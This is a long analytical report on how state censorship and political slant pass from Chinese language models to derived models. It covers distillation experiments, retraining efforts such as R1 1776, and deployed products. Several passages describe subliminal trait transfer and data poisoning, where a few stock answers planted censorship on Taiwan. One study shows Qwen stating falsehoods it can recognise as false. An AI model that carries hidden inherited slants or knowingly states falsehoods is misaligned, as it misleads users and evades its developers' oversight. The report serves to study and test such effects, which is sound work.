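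Liking an animal is very different from holding a political position. In most experiments the teacher model likes the thing being tested, so, as *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* points out, the results can't show whether the student acquires the preference or only mentions the thing more readily. This distinction matters for politics, because a model that brings up Taiwan more often hasn't necessarily adopted anyone's view of it. However, *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that a student can also pick up traits related to the teacher's own, so a slant on one topic might spread to related topics.

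The closest experiment to censorship is probably by Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*. They altered the internal activations of two chat models, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, trained students only on the altered models' harmless answers, and then gave the students 100 harmful requests from a standard safety test. The behaviour passed to students of both models, though with Llama 2 only once the alteration was strong enough, and then roughly a quarter to a third of it passed. How a model responds to harmful requests is at least related to how it refuses political ones. But the researchers created the teachers' behaviour artificially, and a Chinese developer's political training may be more complicated to pass on.

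Whether a bias passes on may also depend on how the student imitates its teacher. *Distill to Detect* (Talaei, Chinta and colleagues, 2026) describes biases towards particular brands or viewpoints that show only on the relevant topic but can still pass through unrelated data. In the work it discusses, the signal was entirely in the probabilities the teacher assigned to each possible next fragment of text. A company that runs an open-weight teacher can train on those probabilities, while one that buys answers through an API often gets only the text.

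### CTGT's test with finance tasks

In July 2026, CTGT, a San Francisco company that builds models for finance and other regulated industries, tested whether censorship passes from one model to another. It used DeepSeek V4 Flash to teach finance to OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, then checked whether GPT-OSS-120B had become more evasive about China. CTGT's founder, Cyril Gorlla, described the results in a Hacker News post, *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*.

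A model may answer a question about a Chinese famine badly because it avoids Chinese politics, or because it is bad at history or reluctant to discuss atrocities. To separate these explanations, CTGT wrote 152 pairs of questions, matching a sensitive Chinese subject with a similar subject elsewhere. One pair covers the Great Leap Forward and the Holodomor, the famine in Soviet Ukraine. Four language models from different American companies judged how fully each answer dealt with the facts, giving it a fidelity score from 0 to 100. Their scores had a correlation of 0.948 with a sample of 96 human scores.

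CTGT's benchmark, LineageEval, turns these scores into a gap:

avoidance = 100 − average fidelity

gap = avoidance on the Chinese questions − avoidance on the matching questions

Penligent reports that DeepSeek's avoidance score was 71.21 on the Chinese questions and 25.76 on the matching ones, a gap of 45.45 points. The untouched GPT-OSS model had a gap of 0.43. DeepSeek also answered the matching questions less fully than GPT-OSS did, and subtracting the score on those questions keeps that general weakness from counting as censorship.

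DeepSeek's student had a gap of −1.39, so it answered the Chinese questions slightly more fully than the others. Gorlla wrote that every student stayed within one point of its base, but by Penligent's figures, this one was 1.8 points away. The discrepancy may come from different subsets of questions, and it doesn't change the conclusion because the small shift was away from DeepSeek's behaviour.

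Semafor, which first reported the results, gives the example of a question about detention camps for Uyghurs. DeepSeek's model answered that there was no evidence the camps existed, while the student model answered that evidence shows the Chinese state held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

The result is believable, but censorship had very little chance of transferring in this experiment. Penligent reports that there was no sensitive Chinese content in the training material's 220 prompts, 176 examples of the student's own work, 181 retained answers or 1,574 generated finance problems. Several readers on Hacker News objected that the outcome was therefore obvious. Gorlla replied that most companies distil models for narrow tasks like this one, and that policymakers need data even for results that experts expect. That is a reasonable defence of the test, but it means the result applies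 only to companies that train on similarly narrow data.

DeepSeek and GPT-OSS also started from different weights, and subliminal learning usually fails in that case, as Gorlla acknowledges. DeepSeek wrote very little of the text CTGT used to train GPT-OSS. When GPT-OSS got a finance problem wrong, the software found the first mistake and inserted a short hint from DeepSeek. GPT-OSS then continued on its own, and CTGT trained it on roughly the next 100 fragments of text. In ordinary distillation, the student model imitates the teacher's whole answers, which would carry far more of the teacher's habits.

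The experiment found that one American model, GPT-OSS, did not become censored. It answered questions about China freely both before and after the training. Semafor presented the findings as evidence that censorship is easy to remove, but the experiment doesn't support that because the model had no censorship to remove.

CTGT has an interest in reassuring its customers, which are cautious financial firms, although the models it sells don't use Chinese models, according to Semafor. It has published LineageEval's questions, scoring rules and code, so anyone can repeat the test with other models. Gorlla announced a follow-up in which a Chinese teacher model would train a Chinese base model such as Qwen. He thinks censorship is most likely to pass from teacher to student in that case.

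That follow-up would not test the theorem, which applies only to models with the same starting weights. Two models from the same country usually don't share starting weights. DeepSeek's V4 shares none with Alibaba's Qwen, just as it shares none with GPT-OSS. A Qwen student also avoids some Chinese topics before any further training, so the follow-up would mainly show whether finance training strengthens or weakens existing censorship.

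### Party-line answers from an Nvidia model

The German company Aleph Alpha reported a case that seems to point the other way. On 28 September 2026 it published *Training on the Party Line*, a test of 967 hand-picked questions on subjects sensitive in China. The test classed each answer as balanced, repeating the Party's position, evasive or a refusal. Jarvis AI reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 gave balanced answers 70 per cent of the time and the French model Mistral Small 92 per cent, compared with 17 to 41 per cent for the six Chinese models. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two thirds of the questions.

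Chinese models usually, but not always, gave balanced answers to general questions unrelated to China. When asked about censorship in the United States, Qwen 3.6 began with a fairly balanced description but ended by defending China's management of the internet as a source of social stability. CEIAS found similar drift in answers about other countries.

Even an American model, Nvidia's Nemotron Cascade 2, followed the Party line in 17 per cent of its answers. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, describe it as an open reasoning model that uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time. Aleph Alpha attributes the party-line answers to Nvidia's post-training data. Jarvis AI says that DeepSeek and Qwen models produced about 3,500 of the 9.3 million records in that data.

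The 3,500 records are about one in 2,700 of the 9.3 million, which is surprisingly few for such a large effect. The explanation is quite plausible if the 3,500 includes only records on sensitive subjects. Naseh and colleagues needed only ten stock answers among 1,000 examples to make a Qwen model censor most of its answers about Taiwan. That is a much higher proportion, but the number of examples on a topic may matter more than their share of the whole, since the millions of mathematics and coding records don't teach the model anything else to say about Taiwan. If the 3,500 records instead cover every subject on which Nvidia used those models, few would concern Chinese politics, and the explanation would be much weaker.

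Removing the records and retraining the model would test whether they caused the party-line answers. Jarvis AI mentions no such test, and rightly presents the cause as Aleph Alpha's interpretation. The likely cause also depends on which base model Nvidia used. Cisco (2026) notes that some Nemotron models start from Qwen's weights, while others start from Meta's Llama or from Nvidia's own. If Cascade 2 were built on Qwen, the party-line answers could have come with the weights, and the 3,500 records might have contributed little. The records would be a more likely cause if Nvidia had used its own base, as would the web text that Waight and colleagues found in open training data.

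A party-line answer also would not always point to a Chinese source, because an automated judge will sometimes label an ordinary answer that way. Mistral Small's score provides a rough check. Balanced answers made up 92 per cent of its total, so at most 8 per cent can have followed the Party line, and Nemotron's rate was at least twice Mistral's. Claude's score is a much weaker check because it allows for up to 30 per cent.

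Aleph Alpha sells what it calls sovereign AI to governments and companies, so it benefits when buyers distrust Chinese models and products trained on their output. CTGT has the opposite interest. Aleph Alpha has published its method and example answers, which others can check.

### Whether the topic was in the data

The teacher-student experiments differ in whether the training data included answers on the sensitive topic and whether the two models started from the same weights. These two differences largely explain the experiments' results.

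| Experiment | Topic in the training data | Same starting weights | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1's stock answers on Taiwan used to train Qwen2.5 (Naseh and colleagues) | Yes | No | Strong censorship |
| DeepSeek's distillation of R1 into Llama 70B | Probably, in a few samples | No | New refusals on political topics |
| Number sequences from a teacher that loves an animal | No | Yes | The student often acquires the preference |
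| Finance hints from DeepSeek V4 Flash to GPT-OSS (CTGT) | No | No | No sign of censorship |
| Post-training of Nemotron Cascade 2 (Aleph Alpha) | Possibly | Unclear | Party line in 17% of answers |

The mathematics of subliminal learning suggests why the topic of the prompts matters so much. When the prompts are number sequences, a trait changes the outputs of two unrelated models in unrelated ways. But a pro-Beijing slant makes both models more likely to answer prompts about Taiwan by writing that it is part of China, so imitating those answers moves the student towards the slant whatever weights it started from. This ordinary learning from examples also explains why Llama moved when Waight and colleagues trained it on state news without a teacher model.

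CTGT's and Aleph Alpha's findings are therefore compatible. A company that uses a Chinese model to generate narrow technical data for an unrelated American model probably runs little risk of passing on the Chinese model's politics. The risk is much greater if the data consists of general conversations, because a few of them may concern history or current affairs. Searching the data for political subjects before training takes little effort, and a stock answer about Taiwan is easy to find, unlike traits hidden in number sequences.

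None of these experiments tested whether political censorship passes through unrelated data when the teacher and student share the same starting weights. Companies create that combination when, for example, they train a pretrained model on answers from its own chat version. Qwen would be a good subject, since the chat version of Qwen2.5 differs from the pretrained one mainly on sensitive Chinese topics. A researcher could have the chat version solve finance problems, train the pretrained version on the full solutions, and score it with CTGT's question pairs. Comparing it with a second student, trained on an American model's solutions to the same problems, would show how much of any change came from the teacher.

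## Attempts to train out inherited censorship

In 2025, two American companies tried to retrain DeepSeek-R1 to answer the political questions it avoided. The search company Perplexity released its version, R1 1776, in mid-February, and Microsoft followed with MAI-DS-R1. In the companies' own tests, both models answered nearly everything R1 declined. It is much less clear whether the new answers are accurate. Compressing the weights of one version of R1 1776 also brought the refusals back.

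### How Perplexity retrained R1

Perplexity had a commercial reason to change R1. When asked how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price, R1 made no forecast and restated China's claim to the island, according to eWeek. Perplexity's modified version, R1 1776, gave a financial analysis that included the risk of Chinese retaliation against American firms.

Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* quotes Perplexity's account of its method. Human experts identified about 300 topics that the Chinese Communist Party censors. Perplexity then built a classifier to recognise these topics in several languages, and used it to find questions from users who had given permission. This produced 40,000 prompts, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*. Perplexity said finding accurate, well-reasoned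 answers to them was one of the hardest parts. It hasn't disclosed where the answers came from.

Perplexity tested the model on more than 1,000 examples in several languages. Its model card, *R1 1776*, explains that human annotators and language models judged how likely the model was to evade a question or give an overly sanitised answer. The card also reports that R1 1776 matched R1 on mathematics and reasoning. But a test for evasion doesn't check whether answers are true, so a frank answer with invented details could pass.

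Naseh and colleagues gave R1 1776 their 10,030 English prompts, all of which R1 had censored, and found no censored answers. They had also found a way to make R1 answer most of these prompts, so they could compare the two models' accuracy on a sample of 600. GPT-4.1, used as a judge, rated R1's answer more accurate in 58 per cent of the pairs, and a second OpenAI model, o3, did so in 62.5 per cent. In one answer, R1 1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for democracy. GPT-4.1 judged both claims false and R1's account of Qin's activism correct.

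The difference is modest, and Naseh and colleagues were comparing Perplexity's model with their own alternative, but it suggests that R1 had already learned many of the facts it withheld. The retraining may even have added errors. If Perplexity's training answers contained details that R1 had never learned, they may have trained R1 1776 to supply such details whether or not it had learned them.

### Chinese answers and compressed weights

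R1 1776 did worse in Chinese than in English. For China Media Project's *Rehabilitating DeepSeek*, published in early March 2025, researchers tried the free version on Perplexity's site. It handled most contentious topics with more nuance in English, but its Chinese answers had hardly changed. It still called Taiwan an inalienable part of China since ancient times and said the government had done an excellent job on human rights in Xinjiang. The same month, a developer known as xlr8harder gave several models 50 requests critical of the Chinese government, and R1 1776 refused many of those written in Chinese, according to BusinessGhana's *AI's answers on China differ depending on the language, analysis finds*.

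Compression may explain some of this. Rager and colleagues tested a smaller version of R1 1776, which Perplexity had made from DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter distilled Llama model. The model refused ten groups of topics when each weight was stored in 8 bits, but none of those ten at the usual 16 bits. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's public API had been running a compressed version, although Perplexity had run its own tests on the uncompressed one. The company had fixed this by 8 April 2025.

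Rounding probably brings the refusals back. Compression replaces each weight with the nearest value on a coarser scale, and retraining often changes a weight by less than one step. Suppose the steps are 0.01 apart and retraining moves a weight from 0.5120 to 0.5135. Both values round to 0.51, so compression erases the change. When this happens to enough weights, much of the correction disappears. Rager and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but they cite earlier work in which compression changed a model's behaviour.

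Compression can't explain everything the China Media Project found, because the compressed model censored in English as well as Chinese. Perplexity's training prompts may also have included too little Chinese. Either way, a company should test the exact copy it will run. Hugging Face lists 12 compressed versions of R1 1776, and the uncompressed model's results don't show whether any of them censor.

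### Microsoft's version and the side effects of removal

Microsoft trained MAI-DS-R1 on about 350,000 examples in several languages, covering topics on which people had reported bias. It added 110,000 safety examples from the public training data of Tulu 3. R1 wrote the reasoning and answers for both sets, according to the catalogue page for *MAI-DS-R1*. Because the answers came from the censored model, this method can work only on subjects where R1 can answer accurately.

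The test for censorship used 3,300 prompts in 11 languages on topics that R1 had blocked. Microsoft reports in its model card that MAI-DS-R1 "blocked 99.3% of samples", evidently a slip for "answered", and that R1 1776 did equally well. MAI-DS-R1 scored higher on a scale from 0 to 4 for how well an answer addresses the question. Because the scale measures relevance, it has the same gap as Perplexity's test, and a fluent statement of Beijing's position can score well as an answer to a question about Taiwan.

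Training a model to answer political questions it used to decline may also make it more willing to answer dangerous ones, which is presumably why Microsoft included so many safety examples. On 320 prompts from a standard test of harmful requests, MAI-DS-R1 produced less harmful content than either R1 or R1 1776. Microsoft also found that R1 1776 had become significantly worse at mathematics problems written in Chinese, a loss that Perplexity's tests had not shown. Microsoft was comparing its own model with a competitor's, but the result is a good reason to check a retrained model's ordinary skills in every language the product supports.

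### Facts that Qwen states only some of the time

Perplexity and Microsoft trained directly on the censored topics, so their results can't show which facts the model already had and which it learned from that training. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, avoided this problem by using no training data about the censored topics.

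The researchers had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions on 12 subjects, including Falun Gong, Tibet and the Great Leap Forward, and put each question to Qwen3-32B five times. They kept the 100 questions with the least accurate answers, using 10 to tune their methods and the other 90 to test them. They also compiled a reference list of more than 1,500 facts from GPT-4.1 mini's answers. Gemini 3 Flash checked these facts and graded Qwen's answers.

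Qwen3-32B refused only 6 per cent of the time, but 37 per cent of its answers contradicted at least one fact on the list. The 37 per cent is far above its rate on ordinary political questions, because the researchers chose the questions that produced the most falsehoods. On many of these questions, Qwen gave a false answer on one attempt and a true one on another. The table shows the results of the researchers' attempts to make Qwen3-32B and a smaller Qwen model more honest.

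| Method | Qwen3-32B: facts stated | Qwen3-32B: answers with a falsehood | Qwen3-VL-8B: facts stated | Qwen3-VL-8B: answers with a falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 37% | 14% | 45% |
| Instruction to be honest or accurate | 57% | 35% | 17% | 36% |
| Training on examples of honesty | 55% | 33% | 52% | 37% |
| Truthful answers on other subjects placed in the prompt | 72% | 21% | 34% | 48% |
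| GPT-4.1 mini, for comparison | 82% | 4% | 82% | 4% |

After honesty training, the smaller model's answers included 52 per cent of the facts, up from 14 per cent, even though the training examples had nothing to do with China. This is the best evidence that the facts were already in the model. They didn't come from a Western model's answers either, since training usually worked better with examples generated by the censored models themselves.

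Another result makes it less likely that an inconsistent model is just guessing. When the researchers showed Qwen3-32B its own answers as if another model had written them, it flagged 81 per cent of the false ones and only 8 per cent of the true ones. A model that was guessing couldn't separate them so well. The smaller model separated them less well, flagging 95.5 per cent of its false answers and 29 per cent of its true ones.

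Some methods that did not target honesty also made Qwen more truthful. Filling the prompt with unrelated conversations helped, as did training on ordinary chat examples, unless DeepSeek had written the answers. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that such methods work by disrupting the censorship training. Simply instructing the smaller model to be accurate made its false answers less common, but its refusals rose from 18 to 35 per cent, so much of the apparent improvement came from the model refusing to answer.

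No method removed all the false answers. The best result for Qwen3-32B, using another style of prompt, left falsehoods in 17 per cent of answers. The same prompt worked better on larger models, cutting the rate from 38 to 6 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-0528 and from 44 to 14 per cent for Qwen3.5-397B. GPT-4.1 mini's rate, by comparison, was 4 per cent, which is probably about the lowest possible on this test.

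### Why fewer refusals don't mean more accurate answers

A developer can stop refusals just by getting the model to answer, but this may leave state framing in the answers, because correcting it requires changing their content.

Casademunt and colleagues also tested versions of both Qwen models that volunteers had altered to stop them refusing to answer. Refusals fell below 1 per cent. The share of answers containing a falsehood fell from 37 to 23 per cent on Qwen3-32B but did not fall on the smaller model.

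The difference is clearer on questions about Taiwan. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026) compared Qwen3.8-Flash-Next with an "uncensored" community version, in English and in both Chinese scripts. The altered model no longer refused any question about 1989, but it still affirmed in all three scripts that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic. Ko used copies compressed to 2 bits per weight, so the full models may behave differently, but the result resembles what China Media Project found in R1 1776's Chinese answers.

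Alibaba's own Qwen models have moved in the same direction without anyone altering them. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured refusals and state framing separately in nine models that describe images. Across four generations of Qwen, refusals fell while state framing rose. The four models also differ in size and design, so politics may not be the only cause. When a model describes the man who stood before the tanks in 1989 as part of a military parade, the user has no sign that anything is missing, whereas a user who gets a refusal at least knows to look elsewhere.

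If a base model refuses 30 per cent of questions about Xinjiang and its derivative answers all of them with the Chinese government's account, the refusal rate drops to zero but more users receive propaganda.

### Cost and the choice of topics

Naseh and colleagues consider a model as large as R1, which has 671 billion parameters, beyond an academic group's resources to retrain. Casademunt and colleagues trained only their two smaller models and relied on prompting for the largest ones. Fine-tuning a model with 8 or 32 billion parameters is much cheaper, and many companies can afford the computing. But China Media Project points out that any cost discourages companies from retraining, and that no standard requires it or sets out how to do it.

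Knowing what to test is harder. Perplexity could search its users' questions for 300 topics that its experts had named, but a small company selling tax software has neither the experts nor the questions. Published question sets help, but they include only what their creators thought of. Rager and colleagues' search for forbidden topics needs no such list, and it found refusals in the compressed R1 1776 after the model had passed Perplexity's fixed test. The method requires control over the opening words of an answer, which open weights allow and most popular APIs don't. It also finds only refusals, so it would miss an answer like Kimi's, which praised the Party's leadership in response to a question about how Australia views the international order. No list of Chinese political topics would have led anyone to ask that question.

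A list made for one base model may also suit another badly. In an online summary of *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, the researchers report that GLM, MiMo and Kimi scored high for honesty on questions chosen because Qwen answered them badly. CEIAS, however, found that Kimi drifted into Party messaging more often than Qwen. New releases also change the problem. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) noted two changes in how R1 handled sensitive questions after DeepSeek updated it in May 2025. Perplexity and Microsoft had corrected the earlier R1, and their work does not help a company that builds on a later model. According to OpenRouter's *MAI DS R1*, no provider on that service has offered Microsoft's version since 12 December 2025.

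A company that can't afford this work can instead have the model check its own answers on sensitive subjects. Qwen3-32B did this fairly well, but about one false answer in five would get through. The company can also choose a less censored base model, which is probably better if its users will ask about history or politics.

### Who decides what the corrected answer says

So far, AI companies' models have done much of the work of writing the new answers and setting the standard for judging them. R1 wrote Microsoft's training answers, and GPT-4.1 mini supplied the facts for Casademunt and colleagues' test. Naseh and colleagues treated OpenAI's o3-mini as relatively unbiased on China, and GPT-4.1 judged R1's answers closer to o3-mini's than R1 1776's were in 70 per cent of comparisons. This result measures similarity to an American company's model, so it is useful only to the extent that o3-mini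 is right.

The same methods can push a model towards any position. A four-sentence system prompt raised the score of Ko's altered Qwen to between 0.93 and 0.97, on a scale where higher scores are closer to Taiwan's official view. *Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment research could serve censors, warns that governments and companies can use these methods to impose their views. It cites China's rules and the Trump administration's pressure on American companies to change their models.

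On Hugging Face, anonymous users made a cruder version of this complaint in the thread *Thank you, Perplexity 感谢你,Perplexity*. One wrote that Perplexity had mostly fed the model anti-China propaganda and was reinforcing its own bias. Others replied that anyone who preferred the original model could still use it.

The complaint is weak when applied to documented facts such as the shootings of 1989. Taiwan's status is harder, because a good answer has to report who governs the island, what Beijing claims and how other governments respond, without adopting any government's position. Automated scoring can discourage such answers. Ko found that keyword rules gave failing marks to the models closest to Taiwan's position, mostly because those models had attributed Beijing's claim to Beijing or denied it.

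One commenter in the thread demanded that Perplexity publish its training data. Anyone can download R1 1776 and test its responses, but without the 40,000 training prompts and their answers, outsiders can't check whether Perplexity only corrected facts or also changed the model's political slant.

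## Reports from products in use

In December 2024, owners of Boox e-readers found that the AI assistant on their devices refused any prompt that mentioned Winnie the Pooh. Chinese censors block the name because people use it to mock Xi Jinping. The base model, the host's filter and the seller's own choices all shape the answers customers get from such a product. Reports about these products are much less systematic than the controlled tests, and it is often unclear from them which part caused the behaviour.

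### Boox changes its supplier

Boox is a Chinese company that also sells its ebook readers abroad. According to The Decoder's *Chinese ebook reader Boox ditches GPT for state-censored China LLM pushing propaganda* (2024), Boox's AI assistant used GPT-3 through Microsoft's Azure cloud until the company switched to a model from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. A Reddit user called HIVVIH noticed the change and posted screenshots.

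*Boox devices now shipping with China-aligned AI assistant?*, a forum thread by BionicGecko (2024), preserves the text of that post. When HIVVIH asked about terrible things Russia had done, the assistant called the view one-sided and praised Russia for "promoting stability in regions like Syria". It also denied that China was committing genocide against the Uyghurs. HIVVIH found that it readily criticised countries other than China and its allies.

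Posts about the censorship disappeared from Boox's own Reddit forum. By 28 December the company had reportedly gone back to an OpenAI model, still without a statement. The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models* later repeated that account. Nobody outside the company knows why it had switched away from OpenAI.

Boox was probably wrapping a hosted model, since it switched suppliers and back so quickly. The block on one name looks like a keyword filter, and the fluent defence of Russia looks like the result of training or a hidden system prompt. The screenshots aren't enough to tell these causes apart, and outsiders can't repeat the questions on another host because the reports don't identify which ByteDance model Boox used. The case shows that a wrapped product's politics can change suddenly, without any change to the device or notice to its owners.

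### Two Indian versions of DeepSeek

*Leapfrogging to Autocratic AI*, published in the China Media Project's Lingua Sinica, tested two Indian products in February 2025. This test is more informative because it also ran the unmodified DeepSeek model behind each product for comparison, on platforms outside DeepSeek's control. The researchers asked every question twice.

Yotta Data Services, a young cloud company, advertised its chatbot myShakti as India's first "sovereign" generative AI. The chatbot used a smaller version of R1, and its answers read the same as the original's. It described China's human rights record in Xinjiang as one of "significant achievement and progress". When the researchers asked about a decline in press freedom without naming a country, it answered about China. It sometimes said that Demchok, a stretch of the Himalayan border that India and China both claim, had been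 Chinese since ancient times, and sometimes placed it in India. It also listed criticisms of Prime Minister Narendra Modi in full.

This is the expected result when a company hosts the weights and changes nothing. Running a model on Indian servers can keep users' data in India, but it doesn't change what the model learned in training.

Krutrim, the AI arm of the ride-hailing group Ola, offered the full DeepSeek R1. Its version answered sensitive questions about China in detail and called the border disputed. But it wouldn't answer any question about Modi, even who he is, and replied that it did "not have a fully formed response". The unmodified R1 answered these questions, so the refusals must have come from Krutrim. The company didn't apply them to all its products, since its own model, Krutrim V2, answered a question about India's fall in the press freedom index that its version of R1 refused.

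Lingua Sinica suggests that Krutrim applied DeepSeek's censorship architecture to Indian subjects. The evidence for this is thin, because a keyword filter or a short system prompt would produce the same fixed reply to any mention of Modi, and a company could add either to an American model just as easily. China Media Project's *DeepSeek's Democratic Deficit* (2025) says only that Ola "appeared to adapt" R1 to India's information controls.

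The government's role is also easy to overstate. Krutrim and Yotta are both private companies, and Lingua Sinica reports no order from officials. India's IT minister had said that domestic companies could host DeepSeek locally, and a March 2024 advisory told AI developers to avoid bias and threats to elections. The ministry later limited that advisory to large platforms, so it probably covered Krutrim but not Yotta. This might explain why the two products differ, though Krutrim may simply have been cautious. Even so, Lingua Sinica's *The Risks and Rewards of Chinese AI* (July 2026) lists the Indian case under research on governments that tried to retrain DeepSeek.

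### How "Guided Intelligence" tested ten companies

*Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project study by Colville, Yang and colleagues with funding from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, is the widest survey of derivatives in use. They tested models from ten companies, some Chinese originals and others built on Chinese models, and found none completely free of "information guidance", the Chinese Communist Party's policy of steering public opinion by choosing what people hear as well as blocking content.

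In this qualitative study, Colville and colleagues mostly ran the models on their own machines or through independent hosts, which kept the original company's service filter out of the test. They opened a new chat for each question and asked it three times if the first answer left reasonable doubt. Then they read the answers for signs of two styles, which they call hard and soft propaganda. Hard propaganda is short, full of official slogans, and presents the government's line as the only truth. Soft propaganda looks like an ordinary chatbot answer but plays down criticism or replaces the requested fact with something more flattering. When they asked how many children died in badly built schools in the 2008 Sichuan earthquake, DeepSeek gave no figure and described the government's "swift" response.

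The study's best single piece of evidence for inheritance comes from a model that the Japanese company ABEJA built on Qwen2.5. Japan's economy ministry has given ABEJA 100 million yen to develop models. When asked in Japanese about human rights in Xinjiang, the model presented both the allegations and Beijing's denials. In one attempt, it said that Alibaba Cloud had developed it and that it was "inclined to support the official position of the Chinese government". A Japanese company is very unlikely to have trained its own product to say that, so the statement almost certainly came from Qwen2.5's weights.

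The same model acknowledged Japan's control of the Senkaku Islands when the question used their Japanese name. When the researchers added the Chinese name, Diaoyu, it called the islands inalienable Chinese territory.

For Moonshot's Kimi-K2-Thinking, the researchers compared the weights on Hugging Face with the chatbot on Moonshot's international site, which could search the web. The Hugging Face version followed the official line on Xinjiang, Taiwan's democracy and religious freedom. The chatbot gave balanced answers to some of the same questions, citing sources such as Human Rights Watch. On others, it began to answer from foreign sources, then stopped and showed a refusal. Moonshot's search tool therefore seems to have made Kimi's answers more balanced, while a filter seems to have censored some of them. A company that runs the weights itself without a search tool would get neither effect.

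One of the researchers' examples of soft propaganda is less convincing. In all six attempts, the Kimi chatbot's first suggestion for a Uyghur cultural exchange was a Hong Kong university's study tour of southern Xinjiang. But a search engine may rank the tour highly because its title matches the question, and the researchers found no definite link between the university and Xinjiang's government.

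### Local rules in NurAI and K2-Think

Zetrix AI, a Malaysian company that runs e-government services, launched NurAI in August 2025 as a chatbot aligned with Islamic law. It is built on DeepSeek-V3, and DeepSeek staff gave technical help, Bloomberg reported at the time. Zetrix presents NurAI as an alternative to both Western and Chinese models, and Malaysia's deputy prime minister praised it at the launch. The company also works with a state enterprise from the Chinese province of Guangxi. NurAI's weights are not public, so Colville and colleagues could test only the finished product.

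NurAI gave a balanced answer when asked in English about the history of Taiwan "as its own country". When the researchers mistyped this as "it's own country", it replied that Taiwan had been an inalienable part of China since ancient times. They think typing errors make the model fall back on DeepSeek's original training. That is possible, since a company's fine-tuning examples probably contain few typing errors. The difference could also be chance, because chatbots vary their answers. If NurAI gave the official Chinese answer half the time regardless of spelling, one try with each spelling would produce this result one time in four. With three tries each, all six answers would fit the pattern one time in 64. The study doesn't give the number of tries for this question.

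NurAI's answers in Malay mix Chinese political positions with religious language. It treated support for Taiwan's democracy as contrary to an "Islamic perspective" that recognises the One-China principle. When asked whether Xi Jinping is a dictator, it advised against labelling people hastily. DeepSeek's training probably supplied the political positions and Zetrix's training the religious language, but testing the finished product can't confirm this.

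Some of the slant in NurAI's answers may come from search results rather than its base model. When asked about China's human rights reputation, NurAI listed the accusations together with a claim by China's foreign ministry that 120 countries support its policy. The only visible sources were articles from two Indonesian news outlets that have cooperation agreements with Chinese state media. If NurAI retrieved these articles while answering, the same search tool could supply the same claims to an American base model.

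NurAI's restriction on gay rights is evidently local. When a user asked in English or Malay how to protect their rights as a member of the LGBT community, NurAI said that Islamic teaching did not permit this and recommended repentance. Zetrix markets the product as adhering to Islamic teaching, and nothing in the answer resembles Chinese political messaging.

A university in the United Arab Emirates built the model K2-Think on Qwen2.5. Colville and colleagues asked it about abuses in prisons that the UAE ran in Yemen. It gave the facts in English, but in Arabic it called the same information unreliable, cited the government's denials, and said any allegations needed an "objective" investigation. The researchers thought this resembled the Chinese government's rhetoric, and they see K2-Think as an example of a country using Chinese technology for its own information control.

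Several explanations fit equally well. The university may have trained the model to protect the UAE, Arabic news text may favor the UAE, or Qwen may have learned from questions about China to defend any government accused of abuses. Asking the original Qwen2.5 the same question in Arabic would help separate them. If it answered frankly, the change would have come from the university's training, though it might still be an unintended effect of the Arabic data.

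Singapore provides a clearer example of government backing. Colville and colleagues report that a government-supported model trained from Qwen3 repeated propaganda in some languages but not in others. The copy they cite stores its weights in 8 bits, and the same kind of compression brought refusals back in one version of R1 1776. Compression may therefore have affected their results, but this is less of a concern because they checked some questions on both compressed and hosted models.

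### What ten out of ten means

Tests like these can show that a behaviour exists but not how common it is, because the researchers reported examples rather than rates. One answer naming Alibaba Cloud, for instance, is enough to establish that ABEJA's model kept something from Qwen.

"None completely free" is also a strict standard, since one slanted answer is enough to fail it. All ten companies' models were Chinese or built on Chinese ones, so the study has no comparison group, and American models might fail too. Waight and colleagues found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models write more favourably about China when they answer in Chinese. A count by company also doesn't show the large differences between models. Colville and colleagues say that DeepSeek-R1-Zero has almost no information guidance, while the later R1-0528 has some of the most.

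The survey also doesn't measure how much a derivative inherits from its base model. When asked about China's international reputation, Qwen2.5 listed criticisms in English, while the derivative from the Japanese company ABEJA gave hard propaganda in Japanese. This comparison can't show that ABEJA made Qwen worse, because the language changed along with the model. Asking both models the same questions in Japanese would have been more useful than adding an eleventh company.

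### Cursor's undisclosed base

In March 2026 the American company Anysphere, which makes the code editor Cursor, released a programming model called Composer 2 without naming the model it was built on. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, a user called Fynn intercepted the editor's requests and found a model name containing "kimi-k2p5-rl". The name suggested that Composer 2 was Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 with added reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. Anysphere had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model, and it quickly did the same for Composer 2.

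Lee Robinson, a vice-president at Cursor, confirmed the connection within hours, and the co-founder Aman Sanger called the failure to disclose it a mistake. Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a message that Willison (2026) reproduces, and said the company used Kimi through the host Fireworks AI in an authorised commercial partnership. (Kimi's licence has attribution terms, which raise a separate legal question.) Cursor now names the base model, for instance in Rush's post *A technical report on Composer 2*. The successor, Composer 2.5, also starts from Kimi K2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

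eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Robinson played down the connection by saying that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from the base. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) gives the figure as a quarter of the pretraining. Both figures are poor measures of how much of the base's politics the final model inherited. Naseh and colleagues changed most of a model's answers about Taiwan with ten examples, which take almost no computing. Training on code can use far more computing and may still leave such answers unchanged.

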